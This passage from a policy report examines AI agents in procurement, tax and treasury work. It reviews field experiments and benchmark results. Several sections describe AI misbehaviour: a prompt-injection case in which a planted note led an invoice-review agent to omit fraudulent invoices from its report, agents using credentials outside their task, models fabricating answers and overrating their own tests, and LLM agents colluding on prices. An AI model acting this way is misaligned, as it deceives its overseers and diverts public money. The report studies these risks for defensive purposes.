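Suppose a health ministry uses an agent to evaluate bids for twenty refrigerators. An official has already written the specification to match one firm's model, requiring an unusual storage volume and a service office in a particular town. The agent applies the criteria correctly, disqualifies four cheaper bids and records valid reasons. The award then looks more legitimate than if a committee had made it. An agent could be more useful earlier, by comparing the draft specification with products on the market and reporting that only one fits.

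Bidders will also tailor their tenders to the model that scores them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models judge written answers, some of which were padded with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91 per cent of the time, while the stronger GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time. Subtler preferences can remain even in models that resist crude padding. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between items such as consumer products described by a person or by a language model, and found that the models favoured the machine-written descriptions more than human judges did. Neither experiment used real tenders. If the effect carries over, a local workshop that writes its own bid would lose points to a firm that uses a chatbot. A firm with access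 to the same model could also score its draft and revise it repeatedly before submitting, which it could not do with a human committee.

A small preference for polished prose in an AI model that scores bids can change the winner. Suppose a ministry's tender for refrigerators gives up to 30 points for quality and 70 for price, with full marks for the cheapest bid and proportionally fewer for the others. A workshop bids 100 and a larger firm 105, so they get 70 and 66.7 points for price. If both deserve 24 points for quality, the workshop should win by 94 to 90.7. If the model gives the larger firm four extra points for polished prose, that firm wins by 94.7 to 94, and the ministry pays 5 per cent more for the same refrigerators.

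One committee might make this mistake too, but two hundred committees would make different mistakes, some of which would favour the workshop. A briber would also have to approach each committee separately. A single model used across government would repeat the same mistake in every close contest. Brojka warns that a system trained on tenders with hidden corruption would favour the suppliers that corrupt officials had favoured, and would help to legitimise the result.

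Using a model also makes it easier for officials to avoid blame. When a losing bidder complains, the procurement officer can blame the score, the ministry can blame the agency that runs the system, and the agency can blame its vendor. Albania's amendments add a further risk because they also envisage using AI in the complaints system, to freeze and unfreeze tenders automatically. If the same model scored the bids and processed the complaints, it would be handling challenges to its own scores.

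How much an AI procurement agent can help depends on where the corruption happens. At Tembisa, investigators found that lower-level officials who manipulated quotations had caused the largest losses, so software that picked suppliers from the database and collected the quotes itself might have blocked much of the fraud. In the Philippines, legislators and engineers allegedly agreed on kickbacks before bidding began, so an agent that evaluated bids would only have processed paperwork for a decision already made.

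### Bidders with agents of their own

Suppliers can also use AI. A syndicate that needs three competing quotes could have a language model write them in different styles within minutes, which would defeat any red flag based on similar wording or repeated spelling mistakes.

AI bidders might also keep prices high without any agreement between people. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a simulated market in which agents based on language models set prices against each other over many rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not exchange messages. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and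 colleagues, 2025) found that simulated sellers were more likely to collude when they could talk to one another, though the size of the effect varied between models.

Collusion between AI bidding agents would leave no payments to losing bidders and no shared directors for investigators to find. It would require the same few bidders to compete repeatedly and learn from published results. Regular purchases of fuel or cement in a small country might meet these conditions, but a one-off tender for a bridge would not. Publishing every bid helps auditors and journalists, but it would also help the bidding agents. For now, human cartels are a much better documented problem in poor countries, and at Tembisa paying the losers cost the syndicates almost nothing.

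### Is a score easier to audit than a committee?

Defenders of AI evaluation accept some of these faults but argue that committees are worse. A committee can mark a bid "insufficient" with little explanation, and nobody can reconvene the same people a year later to see whether they would reach the same view with the names removed. An auditor could rerun a scoring model on the same bids after swapping the firms' names, shortening the prose or changing the order of the bids, and see whether the winner changed. If these tests revealed a bias, the auditor could also identify every past tender it might have affected. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed made a related argument for numerical scores over verbal grades, and thought that AI could limit outside influence on evaluators.

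This argument is strong where the government keeps what the auditor needs: the bids, the exact version of the model and the instructions it received. A ministry that rents a language model from a foreign company may not be able to recover last year's version, and the same model can give slightly different scores on two runs. In the refrigerator tender, a one-point difference would be enough to change the winner. Publishing the instructions also helps firms write bids that exploit them.

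A simpler design keeps most of the benefit. The ministry can publish a formula for price, delivery time and warranty that any bidder can calculate by hand, and use a language model only to extract those figures from the bids and cite the page for each one. A losing firm could then check its own score. Named people would still judge quality. Much of the gain may come from opening tenders to more firms, which does not require AI. Electronic procurement in India and Indonesia, for instance, improved the quality of public works but did not lower prices.

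## Field experiments on digital payment and tax reforms

In field experiments, researchers persuade a government to introduce a reform first in some places or cases, chosen by lottery, and compare these with the rest. Most evaluations and audits of financial systems lack such a comparison. With enough places or cases, the lottery makes the two groups similar at the start, so the reform is the most likely cause of any later difference.

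Several of the experiments described here replaced an official's judgement with a rule or a score inside a real administration, though none involved an AI agent.

### Senegal: tax inspectors against a risk score

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit. For full audits, which a team conducts at the firm, each tax unit proposed cases on a standard form and a committee in the director-general's office approved most of them. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, inspectors proposed cases without specific guidelines. This freedom lets inspectors use what they have learned about local firms, but also lets them pursue firms that might pay a bribe and spare their friends. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, registered an experiment to test whether a scoring formula would find more evasion.

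To build the score, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to target enforcement at scale*, merged each firm's tax returns with customs records, treasury payments to government suppliers, and the lists of transactions that firms attach to their value-added tax returns. They then looked for discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between sources about one firm, as when a firm declares sales of 100 million francs although ministries alone paid it 160 million. An anomaly is a gap between a firm and its peers, such as a profit margin of 2 per cent in a trade where similar firms report 12. The final score added up points for four discrepancies and six anomalies over four years. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because a low margin may only mean a bad year.

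The researchers chose a simple formula over machine learning because inspectors had to understand why a firm was on the list, and the administration had few digitised records of past audits to train a model on. When they tried a machine-learning model on past cases, it predicted evasion about as well as the formula but was harder to interpret.

The score then selected half of the full audits, and inspectors selected the other half. Each also selected an equal share of the desk audits, and a lottery picked the rest. In 2019 the programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres in the Dakar region. Inspectors could tell which cases they had not selected, because their spreadsheets labelled those cases "New methods". The director-general told inspectors to work through the cases in a set order, but the researchers could not enforce this, and the law did not allow the researchers to change inspectors'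 pay.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that tax audits chosen by an algorithm's score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47 per cent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The same researchers' partial results in 2022 showed similar evasion rates under both methods. Another version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* puts the gap in detected evasion at 89 per cent, while the reproducibility package by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) keeps the figure at 47 per cent. In every version, inspectors were less willing to carry out audits selected by the score.

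### Why the inspectors did better

The researchers put the result down to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

Inspectors specialise by economic sector or area, and they preferred large firms. In the 2022 analysis, the firms they picked declared 53 per cent more turnover on average than those the score picked. The preference makes financial sense, because a firm with sales of 2 billion francs that hides 5 per cent of them conceals 100 million, while a firm with sales of 200 million that hides 40 per cent conceals only 80 million. The score treated low declared sales as a sign of risk, so it tended to select smaller firms.

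There was also little data for the score, because records from customs, the treasury or trading partners existed for only about 28 per cent of taxpayers. When these records existed, the early results suggested that using the score was more likely to uncover evasion than relying on inspectors. Inspectors did better when a firm's own returns were the only evidence.

After spotting an odd figure, an inspector still has to find a breach, set it out in a notice, answer the firm's objections and perhaps defend the result on appeal. The score could indicate that a margin was too low, but someone still had to work out which sales were missing. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the merged data or the firm's three main risk indicators. In the 2022 results, this made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not lead them to find more.

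Better statistical methods would probably not have changed the outcome much. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have detected only moderately more evasion, though any such estimate depends on what the tax office had recorded.

Another explanation is that the inspectors tried less hard on cases they had not chosen. They preferred their own cases even when the firms were of similar size, and the researchers acknowledged in 2022 that inspectors could put unequal effort into the two groups. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes implementation as the main bottleneck in Senegal and adds that firms rated the algorithm's audits less favourably. Digitising more records would be the remedy if the problem were data, but if it were effort, a tax office could buy a much better model and inspectors could still neglect the cases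 it selected. The experiment supports both explanations but does not show how much each contributed.

According to the International Growth Centre, a model in one Indian state accurately identified ghost firms, which exist only to issue fake invoices, but tax collections did not rise significantly. Auditors lacked the time and resources to follow up, and the model's targets did not always match violations they could legally act on.

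Managers' knowledge of their staff can also matter. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at the environmental enforcement agency in Peru, which is outside the regions that supply most of the evidence here. Analysts were randomly given lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, because managers had used their discretion to match cases with analysts. Suggesting a completion date raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

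Tax offices, like procurement auditors, could get better data by picking some cases at random. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained models on Pakistani income tax returns from years when the state assigned audits entirely at random.

### Dakar's property tax, where the algorithm did better

A second experiment with Senegal's tax administration had the opposite result. The tax on a building depends on its potential annual rent, but landlords in Dakar rarely use written contracts and owners rarely report sales, so officials judged values on the spot. During the city's first digital property census, from 2021 to 2023, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026, *Discretion versus algorithms*) randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties to two groups. In one group, officials kept using their judgement. In the other, an algorithm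 predicted each value from satellite images and features that officials recorded on tablets. The researchers also tried a stricter algorithm on the second group that used only location and built area, without input from officials.

Certified real estate assessors valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark. The first algorithm cut the average gap between the official value and the assessors' value by 45 per cent, and the stricter one cut it by 56 per cent. The stricter algorithm did better partly because officials had entered wrong details about the buildings.

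The officials' errors had favoured the rich. The tax code implies an effective rate of 4.4 per cent for the cheapest fifth of properties and 8.6 per cent for the most expensive fifth. Under the officials' valuations, the rates were 3.8 and 1.7 per cent. The stricter algorithm raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6 per cent, and the total amount assessed rose by 68 per cent.

Bribery seems an unlikely cause of the officials' errors. Even with nothing to gain, they undervalued expensive properties in photographs that researchers showed them. They also valued the property in the same photograph 31 per cent lower if they were told that the owner was retired. They had little knowledge of the market and were guessing.

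Sarr worked on both Senegalese experiments, so the contrast is unlikely to come from a difference in the researchers' sympathies. The tasks differed in that a villa is visible in satellite images, while a firm that evades tax tries to make its records look normal. The property algorithm was trained on 4,916 professional valuations, whereas the audit score was built with almost no reliable record of who had evaded tax. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, and the census officials were not trained assessors. Inspectors could also leave an unwelcome audit undone, but officials could not skip a valuation by the stricter algorithm.

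The property algorithm was more likely than officials to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, which could raise poor households' tax bills. For example, a family that owns and lives in a modest house with a rental value of 600,000 francs a year owes 21,600 francs at the 3.6 per cent rate for such homes. If the algorithm estimates the rent at 900,000 francs, the bill rises by half, to 32,400. Officials valued the cheapest properties especially well when they met the owner.

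Knebelmann and colleagues suggest having officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and using the stricter algorithm for the rest. But the government would need to estimate property values to know which are cheapest. If it used the algorithm for this, a cheap house that the algorithm had badly overvalued might never reach an official who could correct the error.

Taxpayers surveyed in Dakar did not object to the algorithm and came to prefer it slightly after hearing that it made the tax fairer. The researchers tested willingness to pay with hypothetical bills, so reactions to real ones could differ.

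### Ghana: better collection and more bribes

In Ghana, property tax collectors struggle to find the owners they need to bill because many streets have no usable addresses. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment run with the municipality of Madina, near Accra. The municipality gave some collectors, chosen by lottery, a tablet with digital maps to guide them to each property, while the others worked as before.

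According to *Technology and Tax Capacity*, collectors with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills and collected 103 per cent more tax, or about 60 per cent more per delivered bill. The researchers explain this with a model in which collectors who spend less time searching can learn which households are likely to pay and return to them.

The International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology* reports that the tablets also seem to have strengthened collectors' bargaining position, so that they extracted more bribes, particularly from poorer households. This finding is less secure than the rise in revenue because bribes are harder to measure than tax receipts. The two findings are compatible, since a collector with a map and a household's details can ask for either the tax or a bribe to overlook it.

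A treasury that counted only revenue would have judged the Ghanaian tablets a success and missed the bribes. A government could make the same mistake with an AI agent that gives collectors a daily list of households and the best time to visit each one. To detect bribes, the government would have to ask taxpayers what they paid and to whom. The experiment took place in a single municipality, so towns with closer supervision might see less extortion or more revenue.

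### India: three attempts to stop theft from the poor

Indian states have tested similar technology on programmes that pay or feed very large numbers of people. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) studies a payment reform in Bihar's rural jobs scheme. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studies biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), by the same three researchers, studies stricter identity checks for food rations in Jharkhand. All three papers examine leakage, the share of public money or goods that never reaches the people it is meant for.

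| | Bihar | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Rural jobs scheme | Rural jobs scheme and pensions | Subsidised food rations |
| People in the study area | About 33 million | 19 million | About 15 million |
| New requirement | An electronic invoice before money moved | A biometric card, for those who had received one | A fingerprint check at the ration shop |
| Effect on theft | Spending fell 24 per cent while employment rose slightly | Leakage from the jobs scheme fell by about two-fifths | No fall from the fingerprint check alone, but a fall once the state used the data to cut deliveries |
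| Effect on eligible people | Longer payment delays | Faster payments and no loss of access | 1.5–2 million lost benefits at some point |

The jobs scheme entitles each rural household to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In Bihar, village councils used to receive money in advance, once officials at two higher levels had approved it, and account for it later. A council could report wages for invented workers, and any check came after the money was gone. Under the reform, a village official entered the workers' details and the sum due in a computer system, which released the money from a state account. This removed the two layers of approval and created a record of who was to receive what before the money was paid.

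Spending fell by 24 per cent, but a household survey found no fall in the work people had done, so most of the money saved had probably been stolen before. The official database also contained fewer fake households, and programme officials' personal wealth fell by 10 per cent. When India extended the reform nationwide, spending on the scheme fell by a lasting 19 per cent. However, workers in Bihar waited longer for their wages, a serious hardship for people who take manual work because they need the money.

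The Bihar reform is the best experimental support for removing layers of review, as some advocates of AI in finance ministries propose. But the layers it removed had been poor at stopping theft, and a clear record replaced them. Not every treasury will meet both conditions.

Andhra Pradesh's smartcard reform left official spending on the jobs scheme roughly unchanged, but more of the money reached workers. Instead of queuing at a post office, where a single clerk could keep part of their wages, people with the new card could collect their money in the village from someone hired by a bank or its contractor and equipped with a fingerprint reader. After two years, only about half of the payments in the reformed areas used the new identity checks. The incomplete coverage was partly a safeguard, because people without a working card could still be paid the old way. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter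 payments* warns that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other states and put a great deal of political effort into the project.

### How Jharkhand cut off eligible families

Jharkhand's ration shops sell subsidised grain to poor households. In 2016 the state began requiring a member of each household to prove their identity with a fingerprint, matched against Aadhaar, India's national identity database. Muralidharan and colleagues compared areas that made the check compulsory early with areas that did so about a year later.

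The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage, probably because it addressed the wrong kind of theft. It can stop a shopkeeper from collecting grain for a household that does not exist, but not from giving a real family four kilograms and recording five. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about a tenth of their benefits.

In mid-2017 the state went further and used the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shopkeeper should still have in stock, then delivered that much less. Leakage fell, but so did the rations that families received, because many shopkeepers had already sold that stock and passed the shortage on to their customers. The state was right that grain was missing, but much of what it recovered came out of families' rations.

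Jharkhand also deleted ration cards that it said were fake. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the researchers' survey found that close to 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, though some of these households may no longer have qualified for rations.

Such a high error rate can arise even when every fake card lacks a linked identity number. Suppose a district has 100,000 cards, 3,000 of them fake, and one in five real households has not managed to link its number. Deleting every unlinked card would remove all 3,000 fakes and the cards of 19,400 real households, so 87 per cent of the deletions would be mistakes. An official who saw only the total would report that the district had removed 22,400 fake cards.

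In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that biometric checks had reduced leakage, "when it does nothing of the sort". They are right about the randomised comparison, since leakage did not fall in the areas with compulsory fingerprints. It fell when the state cut deliveries, which happened everywhere at about the same time, so the study's researchers had to estimate the effect by comparing periods. That evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison but still fairly persuasive, because deliveries changed abruptly.

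The difference between the three states had more to do with who bore the burden of proof than with the technology. In Bihar, the official requesting money had to supply the evidence. In Andhra Pradesh, a person whose card failed could still be paid. In Jharkhand, a poor household had to prove its identity, and if the reader failed or the number was missing, it did not receive its food. A shopkeeper could complain to the officials who supplied him, but a labourer whose card had disappeared from a database might have to lose a day's wages to ask why.

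### Electronic tenders in India and Indonesia

The evidence on procurement is less rigorous than a randomized experiment would provide. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers et al., 2016) compares Indian states and Indonesian provinces that had moved their public works tenders online with those that had not yet, before and after each change. Electronic tendering lets a firm read a notice and submit a bid without visiting the local office, where officials or rivals might turn it away.

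Independent inspectors rated India's rural roads better after the change, and Indonesian projects had fewer delays, though prices did not fall. Winning firms were more likely to come from outside the region, which suggests better contractors had entered the competition. The comparison over time removes fixed differences between places, but places that adopted the system early may also have been improving in other ways.

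A ministry could widen competition in the same way by having an AI agent send tender notices to qualified firms in other provinces and answer their questions. The agent would need no authority over the award.

### From fixed rules to an agent's judgement

The software in these experiments used fixed rules or simple scores. The Senegalese formula always gave a firm the same number for the same data, so researchers could compare its choices with the inspectors' and explain the difference. An agent based on a language model is less consistent, and none of the experiments tested whether such an agent can weigh conflicting evidence.

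An agent could overcome some of the score's limits. It might learn a little of what inspectors know by reading old audit notes, court records and a firm's letters, none of which were in the Senegalese database. But an evader, like a bidder, could word its documents to mislead the agent. Inspectors also learned from visits and conversations that nobody had written down. A tax office could let an agent add cases to the inspectors' lists and record which ones the inspectors refuse and why. This would at least distinguish poor choices by the agent from reluctance among the inspectors.

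The Jharkhand evidence is more directly relevant, because an agent with authority over benefits would have to decide what to do when a record is missing. If it keeps paying a 500-rupee pension to a fake name for one more month while an officer checks, the state loses 500 rupees. If it stops paying a real pensioner, that person may not eat. For benefits, the agent should therefore query a missing record and keep paying in the meantime. A large first payment to a new supplier should wait until the query is resolved.

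An agent that applied the same threshold for suspicion to both would misjudge one of them. The error would also be easy to overlook, since a supplier whose payment is blocked usually has a lawyer and someone to call at the ministry.

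## Tests of AI agents on financial tasks

Laboratory tests, unlike the field experiments, involve AI agents. Most are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed marking scheme, which let researchers compare several models on the same work. Models change within months, so results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

### Closing the books

To close the books each month, accountants match the ledger with bank statements, record costs not yet billed, and explain differences from the budget. In 2025 Penrose, a New York research group, gave popular models a year of records from a real software company and compared their balances with a certified accountant's. The strongest models were usually within 1 per cent after the first month, according to the Australian trade site ifa, but more than 15 per cent off later in the year as errors built up.

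AI models handle single accounting entries better than whole procedures. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows and that the best got 77.3 per cent right. ERP News reports accuracy above 90 per cent for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower accuracy on more complex work.

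*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks and helped build ten imaginary companies, each with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. For each task, the agent received a short request, such as to reconcile two accounts, and had to find the seven or eight files it needed. The experts broke each correct answer into about 14 pass-or-fail criteria. Nine models attempted every task eight times.

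Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 per cent of the criteria, ahead of Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5 per cent. But an accountant needs the whole answer to be right, and scores were far lower by that standard. No model got more than 2.6 per cent of tasks fully right on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5 per cent on at least one. All nine models failed every attempt at 58 per cent of the tasks.

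The researchers examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models and found that most failures came from reasoning and none from mishandling the software. The models usually found the right documents but applied the wrong rule to them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. Health ministries that rely partly on donor grants often have to decide whether to release restricted funds.

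Scores also depended on the budget for each task. When the researchers capped spending at $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 per cent of the criteria and Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2 per cent. With a $50 cap, the two were within four percentage points of each other, but Claude Fable 5 used an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25. Depending on the model it chooses, a treasury with little money for computing could therefore get a much worse agent than a leaderboard suggests, or one that nearly matches a more expensive model for about a sixth of the price.

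Scores have risen since July. Gemini 4 Argon leads Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, meeting 71.5 per cent of the accounting criteria, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4. Mercor, which runs the test, has cut it to 100 tasks and changed how it averages attempts, which may explain some of the rise. The best models still complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

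The test probably makes agents look worse than they would on routine vouchers. The researchers selected tasks on which three strong models had scored badly, and Mercor sells data for training AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing what models cannot yet do. But the tasks also came with a clean set of files, which a weak treasury could not supply.

### Building a checker for supplier invoices

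A ministry is more likely to commission an invoice checker than to give its invoices to a chatbot, and an AI model may write much of the checker. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement. A model interviewed a simulated business user, explored sample data and built an agent, which then reviewed 60 new supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. Points depended on whether the agent flagged the right invoices, named the fault and gave a reason that a human reviewer could act on. The sample data contained no examples of several kinds of fault, so the model had to ask the user about them.

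Each model built the checker three times. For each invoice, the researchers used the lowest score among the three versions, which penalises models that succeed only sometimes. The models worked either in the researchers' software or in software from the model's developer (Claude Code for the Claude models, Codex for GPT-5.5), with or without instructions to test and improve the checker before submitting it.

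| Setup | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' software, no self-testing | 97% | 33% | 11% |
| Researchers' software, self-testing | 26% | 25% | 0% |
| Developer's software, no self-testing | 55% | 13% | 81% |
| Developer's software, self-testing | 82% | 81% | 16% |

The same model could score 97 or 26 per cent on the same invoices. Self-testing had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance across the benchmark's seven tasks, so these differences mostly reflect variation among three builds. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 72 per cent over its three self-tested checkers in the researchers' software but scored 25 per cent when only the worst result for each invoice counted. Two people who built a checker with help from Claude Code averaged 99 per cent and rated the job among the easiest in the set.

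A ministry should be careful with a vendor's own test results. In 65 per cent of builds, the models scored nearly full marks on tests they had written, which often had fewer than ten examples. Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 16.9 points on its own tests but by only 3.2 on the researchers' tests. The ministry could test the vendor's system on a few hundred old invoices that the vendor has never seen, including some that auditors rejected.

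The models also asked too few questions. Claude Opus 5 drew out 65 per cent of the requirements that the simulated users knew about, the most of any model, while people drew out 83 per cent. In a treasury, many of those requirements would be unwritten rules that are lost when clerks leave.

### Monitoring an agent that spends money

Another set of tests checks whether anyone would notice if an agent's payments went wrong. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated agents that buy online services and pay for them without human approval. They modelled the prices on records of real transactions, then added twenty kinds of fraud. Their detectors were mostly statistical rules based on prices, payees and each agent's past spending. They set the detectors to flag at most about 10 per cent of legitimate activity.

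| What happened in the simulation | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Someone reused a payment's reference number | 96% |
| The agent spent more than its limit | 90% |
| Payments split to stay under a limit | 53% |
| Money sent to a substituted payee | 6% |
| Genuine seller charged 15–70 per cent too much | 3% |
| Genuine seller charged full price for a cheaper service | 4% |
| Nothing wrong | 6.5% |

Eight of the twenty kinds of fraud triggered no more flags than honest activity. Overcharging was hard to detect because honest prices in the simulation also varied, and a stricter rule would have refused about a fifth of legitimate purchases. None of the checks the researchers modelled could detect the substitution of a cheaper service. These checks would also miss a delivery with too few refrigerators.

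The test used around 30 examples of each type of fraud, so the percentages could be off by almost 20 points. The researchers wrote the frauds and the detectors, and they work for the company behind the detection software. They stood to gain from good results, but the results were still discouraging.

The median simulated payment was $0.007, and a human review cost 143 times as much. If a treasury spends a dollar to review a $20,000 order of refrigerators, the review costs only 0.005% of the purchase, so the argument for letting an agent pay without review is much weaker.

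### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because every step adds a chance of error. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that older models became less accurate as the chain of calculations grew, and that their early mistakes carried through to the end.

A payment agent can get many payments wrong even if each step is very reliable. Suppose it reads an invoice, matches it to the purchase order, checks the budget line, assigns an accounting code and prepares the transfer. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all five are right for about 95.1 per cent of payments (0.99⁵). About 4.9 per cent of payments would contain an error, or about 9,800 a year for a treasury that makes 200,000.

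Effective checks sharply reduce the number of errors. If a check stops nine out of ten faulty payments and mistakenly stops one in a hundred good ones, about 980 errors get through. The check also stops some 8,800 faulty payments and 1,900 good ones, which gives staff about 43 cases to resolve each working day. An equally good second check would cut the 980 errors to 98 if its misses were independent of the first check's, but it would catch none of them if it missed the same payments.

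Using another company's model for the second check helps only partly, because different models can make the same mistake. Benchek and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 made the same error on one task because they took a cost from the same misleading source. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both mistook the size of one new lease for the total. But Claude Fable 5 solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 that Claude Fable 5 never did, so a second model would catch some errors. The best second check uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the clinic.

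A single mistake can affect every payment. If a new circular raised the treasury's withholding tax on suppliers from 3 to 5 per cent and the agent never received the circular, all 200,000 payments would be wrong. A single scoring model would likewise repeat its bias in every tender.

An auditor can find an error of this kind by checking the rate on any one payment. The 980 scattered errors are harder to find, because a random sample of 50 payments would include at least one of them only about 22 per cent of the time. A treasury could limit the damage from shared mistakes by having the agent prepare a small batch after every change in rules or software, and having an officer check it against the current circulars before the rest go out.

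### Guessing

A language model processing a voucher with no supplier number may fill in one that looks right, whereas a careful clerk would send the voucher back. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

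Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on such questions. Artificial Analysis reported in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of them. In late October the firm had measured 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

If 300 of a treasury's monthly vouchers had an illegible supplier number, then at these rates an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra would make up 177 numbers, and one built on Gemini 4 Argon would make up 12 and return the other 288 vouchers. The real figures would differ, because recalling facts from memory is a different task from reading a voucher, and clear instructions to leave gaps blank might help any model. Gemini 4 Argon also scored highest on the accounting test, so a treasury might not have to choose between a capable model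 and one that rarely makes up answers.

Software can catch many of these guesses. The payment system can refuse any supplier number that is not in the vendor master file, though an invented number might belong to another supplier. An invented reason, such as an agent's note that the clinic has confirmed delivery, is harder to catch, so a treasury could require a link to the confirmation itself.

Accounting tests provide little evidence on whether agents guess when they should ask. Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that would require an accountant to ask a colleague something, although they note that staff accountants do this constantly. They also count wrong and missing figures as equal failures, so an agent loses nothing by guessing.

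### False guidance and prompt injection

An agent in a treasury would read documents written by people who want money from the treasury. A supplier could hide an instruction to the agent in an invoice, an attack called prompt injection. An insider could more subtly alter the guidance the agent consults.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the second danger in agents that used "skills", packages of instructions and files that explain how to do a particular job. In 155 cases the researchers altered these packages or the files around them but kept the user's request legitimate. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

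In one case, an agent reviewed invoices for fraud. A planted note gave it a false reason to believe that somebody had already cleared the changed bank details on several invoices. When the trick worked, the agent left those invoices out of its fraud report, and an officer reading the report would have seen no sign of trouble.

Attack success rates depended on both the model and the software around it. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 15.5 per cent. The rate rose to 33.5 per cent when the same software ran the Chinese model GLM-5.1, and to 50.3 per cent, the highest in the test, when GLM-5.1 ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but still took the harmful action in 41.8 per cent of cases.

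Attacks that misled an agent about which source to trust worked in 58.7 per cent of cases on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for attacks that interfered with the programs it ran. For a treasury, this is worse than the reverse would be, because many more people can write plausible but misleading guidance than can alter a program, and staff who borrow a colleague's password, as happened in Malawi, could put that guidance in the right folder.

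The researchers also tried two defences on a smaller set of cases. Written rules about which sources to trust reduced successful attacks, but the agent also finished less of its ordinary work. Automatic controls blocked some risky actions but did not lower the overall success rate of the attacks.

An agent that resists 84.5 per cent of attempts is much better than one that resists half, but a thief can try again. If each attempt had an independent 15.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, because an agent that rejects a trick once will probably reject it again. Repeated failures also leave evidence if someone keeps and reads the logs. Taking the decision away from the agent is a more dependable defence. If a changed bank account always requires a call to the number already on file, a note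 to the agent cannot get the change approved.

Agents have also used credentials or files they found outside their task. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### People who delegate their cheating

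An honest AI agent can still take instructions from a dishonest official. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants rolled a die and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent of those who reported the roll themselves were honest. Among those who had to write explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, about three-quarters were honest. Fewer than one in five were honest when they only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

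The vague goal seems to have let people profit from a lie without having to state it. Finance ministries often set such goals. A tax director who tells an agent to meet the monthly collection target may get inflated assessments without having asked for them.

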